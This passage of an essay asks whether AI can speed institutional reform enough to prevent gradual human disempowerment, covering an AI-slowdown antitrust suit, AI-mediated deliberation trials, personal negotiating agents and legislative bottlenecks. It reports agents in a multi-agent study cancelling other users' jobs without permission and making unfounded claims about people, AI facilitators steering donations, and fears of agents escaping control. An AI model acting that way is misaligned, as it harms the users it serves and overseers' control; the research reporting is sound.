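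On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together. His immediate concern was that large numbers of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months, rather than that citizens would gradually lose influence. But a slowdown would also give people more time to prevent that gradual loss. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day.

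Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports their argument that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, so that subscribers would get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs must show that a public essay and some public replies amounted to an agreement.

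The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. But the July statement mentioned intense competitive pressure not to, so the law allows the form of slowdown companies are least likely to choose. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had already asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies need not wait for one.

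Neither route looked easy in September. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that he would never agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. He feared that they would use an exemption to stifle competition. Anyone worried about disempowerment could reasonably share that fear, because a private agreement among four companies would give citizens no say in how fast AI develops. A slowdown backed by public authority would need legislation or a treaty, which would also take time.

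AI progress might also slow without anybody agreeing to slow it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will improve without interruption. A shortage of chips or electricity, a recession, or a war could interrupt progress and give reformers more time. But reformers could not count on any of these, and a recession or war would also divert legislatures' attention from reform.

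## How AI could speed up institutional experiments

If reformers cannot count on AI development slowing down, they have to help institutions change faster. The fourth premise of the delay objection is that AI tools will not speed up this change enough. Proponents of the tools reply that people with printing and other earlier tools still had to find new rules by slow trial and error, whereas AI can speed up the trials.

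Some of the history supports them. The secret ballot and the German church ordinances both came late, partly because nobody had worked out a design for people to demand.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question these rules, which took little account of how urgently a patient needed a kidney and may have been unfair to the elderly. Doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, which weighed ten factors, but the process took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation.

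AI could help even if each real trial took as long as before. Suppose a town can try one new rule a year and one design in ten works. It will need ten years on average to find a good one. If AI screened out enough bad designs beforehand that one in three of the rest worked, the average would fall to three years. If ten towns tried different designs at once, the chance of finding at least one that worked in the first year would be 98 percent with AI and 65 percent without it. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the proponents' argument doesn't require AI to speed up elections or court cases, as long as it reduces the number of failed trials.

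### One road rule, from complaint to revision

A rule for sharing road space is a good test, because nearly everybody uses roads and people want different things from them. When Séb Krier lived in London, his neighbours were unhappy about congestion, and the area's streets were closed to cars at certain times. This annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. A council might want to replace this ban with something better.

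A council changing its traffic rules first has to find out who is being harmed, and when. AI can read thousands of complaints alongside traffic counts and separate, for example, danger on the morning school run from noise at night. *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, an OECD study of 50 cases from 22 countries, reports that France used an AI tool to sort the 1.9 million online submissions to its 2019 national consultation. The council could then use software to generate possible rules that combine different hours, charges and exemptions, including some that no official would have thought of.

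AI could then test the candidate rules on simulated drivers and look for loopholes, such as one that lets a delivery firm register its vans as taxis. Cities already use a simpler kind of simulation. In 2023 Helsinki used an AI image generator to show residents and business owners what three central streets might look like without cars in summer. The pictures helped people discuss the plan, but they could not show where the traffic would go.

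The surviving options would go to the public. When the English city of Cambridge consulted residents about design rules for its northern neighbourhoods in 2024, officials estimated that AI had halved the time they spent analysing comments. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, expect much larger savings as computing gets cheaper. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members because they need rooms, trained facilitators and payments, whereas software can summarize one more person's opinion for almost nothing. Enríquez and colleagues add that people still need time to understand each other and change their minds.

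If residents and taxi drivers disagreed, an AI mediator could propose compromises, or each side's software could bargain with the other's. A language model could turn the agreement into a draft by-law, check it against national traffic law and explain it in plain language. In Massachusetts, where legislators file more than 6,000 bills a year, a non-profit already uses AI to summarize them for the public. Once the rule was in force, sensors could show whether drivers behaved as the simulation predicted. If ambulances were getting stuck, the software could suggest a correction the same week, so the council would not have to wait for an annual review.

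All of these steps are possible now, at least in a basic form, but no city seems to have combined them into one process. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) calls the current projects "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". A council can still ignore its residents however quickly AI analyses their responses, and the OECD warns that AI cannot repair the weak connection between public consultations and decisions. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a consultation.

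### Krier's personal advocates

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, wants to go further and let people bargain over much of what councils now decide. Like Hammond, he blames high transaction costs for the blunt rules officials impose on everybody. He proposes giving everyone a personal advocate, an AI agent that learns its user's preferences through conversation and negotiates with other people's agents in the background.

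On the London street, taxis could pay a "cut-through" fee, and the agents could let a woman in labour through for free. A family whose child has asthma could ask a high price for diesel trucks. Suppose 200 households ask an average of one penny each per vehicle, making the fee £2. A taxi passenger who values the time saved at £3 pays it, while a van driver who values it at only £1 takes the long way round. A ban would have stopped both vehicles, and an open road would have let both through without compensating the households.

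Krier also claims that such rules could adjust continuously. Noise limits, kerb space and electricity prices would change with people's circumstances, without years of waiting for a council vote, so that governance "shifts from statute to thermostat". In Williamson's terms, some formal rules would become prices, which already adjust continuously. Krier accepts that investors need predictable rules, and he expects basic property rights to stay fixed while parking and noise remain negotiable.

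But someone first has to decide whether residents have a right to quiet or drivers have a right to the road, because that determines who pays whom. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics, which he describes as slow and captured by special interests. The fast part of his system therefore depends on this slow process. He hopes agents will also improve democratic politics by letting citizens take part in decisions between elections.

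Unequal wealth is another difficulty, because a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply when he needs cash that week. Krier would have governments pay for basic AI agents for the poor, as they pay for public defenders, and would settle questions such as a neighbourhood's character by equal votes instead of bids.

Krier also has to deal with people who hold out for an absurd price. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, he suggests that the owners privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and that software turn these into a single offer at a common price. He argues that owners would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the owner with the highest minimum could gain. If four owners would accept £10,000, £12,000, £15,000 and £30,000, the common price has to be £30,000. The first three cannot raise it by exaggerating a little, but the fourth can claim £40,000, and all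 four will be paid that much if the developer can afford it. To make exaggeration expensive, Krier proposes a recurring fee based on the price each owner claims. A legislature would probably have to create that fee.

Krier acknowledges that rulers cannot make a binding promise not to abuse their power later, since no higher authority can enforce it. This is the hardest case for his argument and the one that matters most for gradual disempowerment. He hopes that open records and automated audits would make abuse riskier for rulers. They might do so while a government still fears its voters, but they would achieve much less once it no longer needs them.

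Krier expects people to adopt advocates from the bottom up. Agents would begin by settling the office thermostat setting, the use of shared space in a block of flats and the division of household chores. People who came to trust them would let them handle parking disputes, then urban planning, then the funding of national public goods, and perhaps one day conflicts between states. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it takes time. If people needed two years of good experience before each of the three moves from chores to national public goods, the process would take all six years that the safety critics allowed.

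### Trials with human groups

Researchers have tested several parts of this process, including the design of rules. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), people played an online investment game in which they could keep their money or share it for everybody's benefit. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to find a way of dividing the proceeds that most players would vote for. The resulting rule reduced the inequality in players' starting wealth and penalized those who contributed little. It won the majority vote and was more popular than rules designed by human players.

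The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps small groups find common ground. Its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, wrote about how people reach agreement by reasoning together. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A ranked-choice vote based on those predictions picks the statements that the group sees. Members then choose a favourite and criticize it, and the machine writes a new version. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

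The trials involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). They worked in small groups, not in the single large assembly that the OECD's description suggests. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. After the round of criticism, the machine gave minority views somewhat more weight than was proportional to their numbers. The same article describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI.

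The newest trials have given mixed results. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss contested policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The language model that ran the chatbot then rated the quality of every relevant message. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would score higher than a randomly chosen video group about 59 percent of the time. The gain was modest, but it took only seven minutes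 per person, and it came mainly from groups whose members disagreed.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. They also worked in groups of three, with AI facilitators in many of the five-minute discussions. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, and people did not speak more equally, although participants felt more included and preferred having the AI there. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a £100 million transport budget, a shift of that size would move £5.5 million without a vote on the change. These were small, fast models from 2025 and the discussions were very short, so better facilitators may help more, but they may also steer people more effectively.

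The closest test of Krier's idea is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *Habermolt* that 159 agents had taken part in 140 deliberations by May 2026. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins new debates on its own, writing opinions and ranking possible group statements. Users can correct anything it has written, and a weekly email invites them to check. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever changed an opinion their agent had written.

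There is reason to doubt that the other 83 were satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. The agents' opinions seem to have reflected the language model's habits instead of their users' views, although the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews. Krier's advocates would have to handle a huge number of small deals in the background, where people are least likely to notice a mistake.

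Low and colleagues also found that the statements agents recognized as their own were usually vague, while statements specific enough for a policymaker to use satisfied fewer agents. For example, a council can get broad agreement that traffic should be "fair to everyone", but a by-law has to specify the hours and the fee.

Two other projects are closer to government. In one, a trial that the think tank Demos runs with Camden Council in London, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed social care. The organizers then randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the borough, and this smaller group discussed the subject over three online sessions. Their ideas went back to the wider public before the group met again to reach its conclusions, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*.

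Kyunghyang Shinmun's *국민연금 개혁안 토론에 ‘인간과 AI의 협업’···시민 250명과 함께하는 ‘정책실험’* describes a 100-minute exercise on pension reform that a South Korean policy research association planned for about 250 people in the summer of 2026. Participants would vote on three reforms and say under what conditions they could accept each one. After more discussion and a second vote, AI would combine those conditions into a fourth reform, which the participants would judge the same day. A pension commission might take months to get that far, but the exercise took place at an academic conference, so nobody's pension depended on the result.

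### Simulated populations

Simulation would be the fastest part of an institutional experiment, because a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. Researchers now use language models to simulate the people a policy would affect. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), for example, uses them to simulate tenants reacting to energy policies. *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026) presents a digital twin (a computer model kept up to date with real data) for a city that wants more homes to install heat pumps.

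These models are useful only if they predict what people do. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) tests this by fitting the simulated population to records from one period and then comparing its predictions with records from a later period that the model has not seen. A council could do the same with its past traffic schemes.

Language models' simulated survey answers can match the public's average but vary too little, and they change when researchers reword the prompt, according to work by Bisbee and colleagues cited in the article on tenants. Suppose real households would accept road fees of anything from nothing to £10, with an average of £2, while simulated households would all accept about £2. The simulation would get the average right but miss the carer who cannot afford the fee and the resident who will sue over it, and opposition to a reform usually comes from people like these.

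Governments might also be tempted to simulate public opinion instead of consulting the public. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* cites this risk from a report by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Simulating residents can help identify bad rules, but it can't replace real residents' consent.

### When every user has their own agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a situation much like Krier's street, in which several people share something scarce and each has their own agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking. The authors compared teams of separate agents that could message each other with a single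 agent that served everybody. The separate agents did worse in all four settings. These are the results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One shared agent | Separate agents after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | Better than the shared agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Code queue | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 97% |
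| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the shared agent honoured it about twice as often.

The agents' failures resembled human ones. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some models from other companies cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission four to seven times per run. Agents also placed group orders before reading their messages. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about somebody.

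This is strong evidence against the idea that personal agents will produce good outcomes just by talking to each other. Better models may not be enough either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that more sophisticated agents can help or harm a group, depending on how much of the shared resource is available per agent.

The comparison does not show that a central authority should decide everything. The shared agent knew every request and had no interests of its own, which is rarely true of a government. Paliskara and colleagues mostly scored the total value that a group achieved, so a group could score very well even if one user got very little. Giving a single system everybody's requests would also create the kind of powerful centre that Buterin wants to avoid.

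The fixes are more encouraging for Krier, because they resemble ordinary institutions and he expects agents to need a layer of institutions above them. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader to rank jobs by value. They gave clinic agents a standing rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere. For group orders, the software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, which fixed 73 percent of the runs that Opus 5 had previously failed. Putting a leader in charge of placing the group order made almost no difference, so a rule that works in one setting may be useless in another. The researchers could test several such rules quickly, which is the kind of experiment that proponents want, although the subjects were programs that would accept any rule.

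### From a small trial to a working institution

Simulations are better at showing that a rule is flawed than at showing that it works. If simulated van drivers find a loophole, officials can confirm it by reading the rule. But real drivers may be better at finding loopholes, so the rule could still have one that the simulation missed.

Trials with people give better evidence about human behaviour. Li and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random, so the chatbot probably did cause the improvement. But their participants were paid strangers, and the whole session took about half an hour. None of them stood to lose an office or an income, or had years to learn how to exploit the procedure. vTaiwan's consultation on Uber involved people with far more at stake, and the agreement it produced did not last.

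Reformers would learn much more from a temporary rule with legal force. The council could charge the road fee on some streets for six months, compare them with similar streets nearby, and let the rule expire unless councillors voted to keep it. AI could help choose the rule and measure its effects, but drivers would still need those months to change their habits.

Faster experiments help answer the fourth premise mainly when a reform is late because it lacks a workable design. Of the Chartists' six demands, only the secret ballot clearly lacked one in 1838. Parliament could have paid its members or abolished a property qualification without any experiment, but there was no majority for doing so. AI would have done little for those demands unless it had also helped to build that majority.

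Proponents have a better case today because some of the institutions that might prevent disempowerment still lack a good design. Nobody knows how to make an AI delegate legally answerable to the person it represents, or how a court could confirm that police robots will obey its orders. Faster experiments could save years in developing these designs.

### Forethought's argument about order

Another reply to the objection is that tools can help without transforming institutions. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the think tank Forethought, argues that when AI is advancing rapidly, developing a protective capability a few months sooner can make it available before the danger it addresses. Its examples include forecasting, automated negotiation, and systems that check whether countries are complying with a treaty.

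Suppose, for example, that in eight months anyone will be able to flood a public consultation with convincing fake residents, and that a good tool for confirming who is real will be ready in ten. Finishing the tool three months sooner would have it ready a month before the threat instead of two months after. But if the tool were two years behind the threat, finishing it three months sooner would still leave consultations exposed for 21 months.

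A small speed-up therefore matters most when the tool and the danger would arrive at about the same time, and people rarely know whether they will. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it, a three-month speed-up has about a 6 percent chance (3 months out of 48) of making the tool arrive before the danger instead of after it. A one-year speed-up has a 25 percent chance. Those odds are low for a single tool, but people could work on many tools at once.

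The argument applies better to some parts of gradual disempowerment than to others. A system that lets a court confirm that automated police will stop on its order has to work before a government relies on those police, so a few months could be decisive. There is no such deadline for dealing with a government's growing dependence on AI revenue, so giving legislators a tool for it a few months earlier would be useful but unlikely to decide the outcome.

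Forethought suggests several ways to speed up a particular tool:

- People can collect specialized data, such as records of past decisions that turned out to be mistakes. For the road rule, this might be a database of traffic schemes and their results.
- They can design evaluations, because developers tend to improve whatever a respected test measures. A good test for negotiation software would give companies something to aim at.
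- They can build software around existing models that helps them with a specific task, even if the next model makes it obsolete.
- They can persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective uses, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.
- They can prepare institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works, with better interfaces, a trusted name or stronger privacy protection.

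The last of these shortens the adoption stage of the lag, while the others mostly shorten the building stage, which was not the main problem. Forethought's approach has a clear advantage over a slowdown because people can usually act alone. For example, a charity can pay for a database without its rivals' consent or an antitrust exemption.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes what such tools might look like. One would attach helpful context to misleading claims anywhere online, as Community Notes does on X. Another would find complicated bargains within minutes by comparing each side's confidential information. Others would arbitrate disputes cheaply, or check compliance with an agreement without revealing the parties' secrets. These sketches are meant to inspire developers, and agents' trouble with a shared food order suggests that much work remains.

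Forethought thinks deliberate effort might speed up profitable tools by only a few weeks or months, because companies will build them soon after they become possible. It thinks tools that have less commercial appeal, or that few people have imagined, could arrive many months or even years sooner. On this reasoning, reformers should leave meeting schedulers to the market and fund the tools that courts and auditors need. Forethought also considers whether this work could speed up AI in general. If it did, institutions might have less time to adapt, even though the tools arrived sooner.

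Its more serious worry is that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. Tools that make promises binding could also make threats more credible, or commit humanity to choices before it understands them. Krier expects the opposite, and imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. But a dozen executives or ministers can agree to use a new negotiating tool this week, while 10,000 residents first have to get agents, trust them and hear about the factory. The design sketches include a system that would let citizens check in detail what powerful institutions are doing, but it could work only if those institutions opened their records first.

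## Which steps of reform still move at human speed

Critics can accept that AI will speed up institutional experiments and still expect reform to come too late. They argue that AI shortens research, drafting and analysis, while elections, court cases and the growth of trust take about as long as before. AI would also speed up the changes reformers are trying to keep up with, so institutions could fall further behind even if they change faster than before.

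### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all form within eight months.

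Technology can speed up without people thinking, talking or learning any faster, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. History would take the same course in less time if everything sped up equally, but if only technology sped up tenfold, people would have a tenth of the time to deal with the same discoveries and crises. It would be as if inventions came at their real pace while everybody was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, wrote that if his side had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

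The IMF took about six years to go from first drafts to a working fund. If technology moved ten times faster, sixty years of technical change would happen in that time, as if officials had begun drafting in 1941 and opened the fund in the economy of 2001.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see asymmetric acceleration mainly as a reason to start early. They recommend building forecasting systems, AI policy advisers and negotiating aids soon enough that people are already using them widely when the acceleration comes. Officials need time to learn and trust a tool, and in early 2025 American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Treaties and changes of office-holders also take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would shorten them dramatically.

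### What a tenfold speed-up saves

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a system can save no more than the time that part takes. In *Amdahl’s law and agentic coding*, the newsletter writer evnm illustrates this with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes.

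The same reasoning applies to reform:

total time = human-paced part + (compressible part ÷ speed-up).

Suppose a reform would take ten years without AI. Six of those years are research, drafting and analysis, which AI can compress, and four are human-paced. If AI does the compressible work ten times faster, the reform takes

4 + (6 ÷ 10) = 4.6 years.

However fast the AI becomes, the reform can never take less than four years. The result depends much more on the human-paced part than on the speed of the AI:

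| Human-paced years in a ten-year reform | Total with a tenfold speed-up | Total with a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 6 | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |

These figures only partly favour the critics. A reform that takes 4.6 years with AI meets the safety critics' six-year deadline, whereas without AI it would take ten years and miss it by four. If AI makes the other steps ten times faster, a ten-year reform meets that deadline as long as its human-paced steps take no more than about five and a half years.

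Nobody has measured how much of a real reform falls into each part, and the split surely varies between reforms. The Chartists' demand for paid members of Parliament, for example, was almost entirely human-paced. The formula also depends on AI leaving the human-paced part unchanged, but that part could grow if AI gives people more to read, check and argue about.

### Bottlenecks in software, business and lawmaking

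Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because AI came to it early and the work passes through clear stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a person, and agents that carry out a task alone.

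Developers who used all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, recorded 180 percent more commits (bundles of related changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but they released only 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work later in the process, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If it were zero, extra code would be useless without more human effort. At 0.25, extra code helps a little on its own, but even an unlimited supply would increase releases by only a limited amount.

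Use of the finished products grew even less. More new apps appeared in the main app stores from mid-2025, but people did not spend more time on new apps overall, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them.

The study was not a randomized experiment, and Demirer and colleagues warn that the numbers may not apply outside software. The bottleneck has also eased. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, all three generations of tools together raised them by three times as much, and better agents may take over more of the reviewing. Lawmaking probably has a tighter bottleneck, because people who review code usually want the project to succeed, while many of the legislators considering a bill want it to fail.

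The economist Kevin Bryan expects similar delays in business. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), his comment for the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists five hurdles for an AI agent in order of difficulty. People have to explain the task to it, and it has to try to do what they asked. It then has to work well among other agents, get information from people who may prefer to withhold it, and win permission from customers, partners and regulators. Only the first two hurdles are purely technical. The rest require changes in "sticky institutions", so Bryan thinks the benefits may lag behind the technology by many years.

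His example of a contract suggests a limit on how much easier AI can make detailed bargains. Two AI agents could negotiate a 20,000-page agreement covering more possibilities than any person could follow, but a person would still have to sign it and might be liable for terms they could not understand. The same problem would arise with Krier's personal advocates whenever a deal was too complicated for their users to check.

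Legislation is especially slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A law can therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

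Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that several American measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest, on a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, took 664 days, and a programme to train government buyers in AI took 445. Neither subject sounds controversial enough to need that much debate, so the measures probably spent much of the time waiting for a place on the agenda. These durations also leave out most bills, since Congress never enacts them.

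### What sets the pace of each step

Whether anyone can shorten a human-paced step depends on why it is slow. Some delays are natural and others are required by law, and some of them protect people.

Election dates are a matter of law, and an election can be held quickly. Britain held its 2024 general election six weeks after the prime minister announced it. But a gap between elections is useful because voters need to see some results before they can judge a government. A government that faced voters every few months could hardly adopt policies whose drawbacks came before their benefits. AI can help voters compare parties' promises more quickly, but it can't give them another year's experience of a policy.

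Ratification can be quick when the people who must approve a change want it. In 1971 American states took 100 days to ratify the constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. Another amendment took 202 years under the same rules. The states had a reason to hurry in 1971, because a Supreme Court ruling would otherwise have made them keep separate voter lists for federal and state elections. The procedure therefore needs only a few months, and most of the delay comes from disagreement or lack of interest. AI mediators might find wording that more states could accept. The need for broad approval also stops a temporary majority from rewriting the constitution, which is especially valuable if AI is helping a few people gain power.

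Treaties require agreement between governments that may be rivals. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that such negotiations take years, while AI models change every month or even every week. It proposes that major economies accept each other's safety tests in high-risk areas. That requires less agreement than a common set of rules, so governments might manage it sooner.

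Litigation is slow partly because the law gives each side time to answer and appeal, which helps courts catch their own mistakes. Some legal systems are faster than others. France's Constitutional Council can review a law before it takes effect, normally within a month, while American courts generally wait for somebody to sue. Courts can also expedite urgent cases, as the US Supreme Court did when it settled the 2000 presidential election 35 days after the vote. However, they cannot expedite every case, and AI is adding to their backlog.

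Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases. People without lawyers accounted for a steady 11 percent or so of those cases until 2022, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Their share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Another study, *The New Pro Se*, finds almost the same increase in about 2.8 million filings.

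These cases did not end sooner than before. Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* adds that the paperwork they generated in their first 180 days had risen by 158 percent per court. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the litigants still won fewer than 1 percent of cases, although about 23 percent ended in a settlement, up from 20 percent. AI may explain only part of the surge, since a detector found AI-written text in 18 percent of the complaints sampled from early 2026, and such detectors make mistakes. But if AI did contribute, it made filing a case easier and gave judges more to do, and the human-paced part of a reform could grow in the same way.

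How fast trust grows depends more on human nature than on law, because people usually come to rely on somebody after seeing them do well repeatedly. AI can supply some of that experience faster. A forecasting system that makes hundreds of checkable predictions a week could build a record within months, while a human adviser might need years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for loyalty, shared ideology or personal acquaintance, and these officials may not be persuaded by a good record. Some reluctance is also healthy, since people who trusted every new system immediately would be easy to exploit.

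Some consequences of a reform take time to appear. A child who starts school under a new curriculum in 2027 will not finish until about 2040, and AI cannot make the child grow up sooner. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows its effects, and hardest to control later, when the effects are clear and people depend on it. Unlike a debate or an appeal, this waiting has no value in itself, so reformers would gain time and lose nothing if AI found early signs that reliably predicted the later result. But a sign such as first-year test scores could turn out to be a poor guide to what pupils eventually learned.

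### Emergency laws, prepared laws and parallel trials

Legislatures can already act quickly. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it, and most of its temporary powers expired within two years. But emergency procedures usually shorten the process by giving ministers more power and everybody else less time to object. In February 1933 Germany suspended basic civil liberties the day after a fire in its parliament building, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. People who worry about losing influence over the state have good reason to fear emergency powers that don't expire.

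A safer approach is to finish the slow steps, such as debates and votes, before there is an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of very rapid progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. For instance, a legislature could pass a law now on the control of automated police that would take effect once an independent body confirmed that AI had reached the trigger.

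People may also agree more readily in advance, because they do not yet know who will gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two countries that might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. But legislating in advance means writing rules for systems that do not exist yet, so the law may fit badly when it applies.

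Reformers can also overlap human-paced steps. Suppose the four years in the earlier example include a one-year trial, a one-year court case about the scheme, an 18-month wait for an election and six months of ratification. If the trial and the court case both take place during the wait for the election, the human-paced part falls from four years to two. With the compressible work included, the reform takes 2.6 years instead of 4.6. The overlap saves two years without removing the vote or the court case, while a faster AI could save at most the 0.6 years of compressible work.

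Some trials can start without a new law. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy, and 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next ten years. One respondent suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority lets people try something under supervision before it writes permanent rules. Several cities or agencies could run such trials at the same time. But a sandbox works only for things an authority can permit on its own, so it would help more with an AI mediator in a planning office than with a new limit on the president.

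### When delegation becomes disempowerment

The remaining way to shorten a human-paced step is to let AI make the decision. This could remove the four-year minimum, but it might also cause the loss of influence that the reform was meant to prevent.

An institution can delegate decisions without losing control over them. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. A legislature can still change the bank's goals or replace its leaders, and economists outside the bank can judge its performance. A council would have similar control over an AI system that adjusted parking charges within limits the council set, provided the council could change those limits and run the car parks without the system.

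Many such decisions together could still amount to gradual disempowerment. A council might be able to take back any one of a thousand delegated tasks but have too few staff to take back all of them. Making each delegation expire unless councillors renew it would help only if they had time to consider the renewals.

A decision can also lose its authority when it is delegated to AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, observe that organizations can change an AI system in days, while skills, laws and customs take weeks, months or years to change. They argue that people stop accepting an arrangement when it bypasses public participation, and then resist it or find ways around it. A rule that AI adopted overnight might therefore take years to enforce, so the time saved would be lost. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to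 test AI among people and other systems that react to it, and to design institutions alongside the AI from the beginning.

One reasonable limit would be to let AI propose any rule and adjust minor ones, while people decide who holds power and what AI may decide. In Williamson's terms, AI could set many prices and help run contracts, but people would keep control of the formal rules. Routine reforms could then become very fast, but the reforms that matter most for disempowerment would still have to wait for people to agree.

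### Companies and opponents have the same AI

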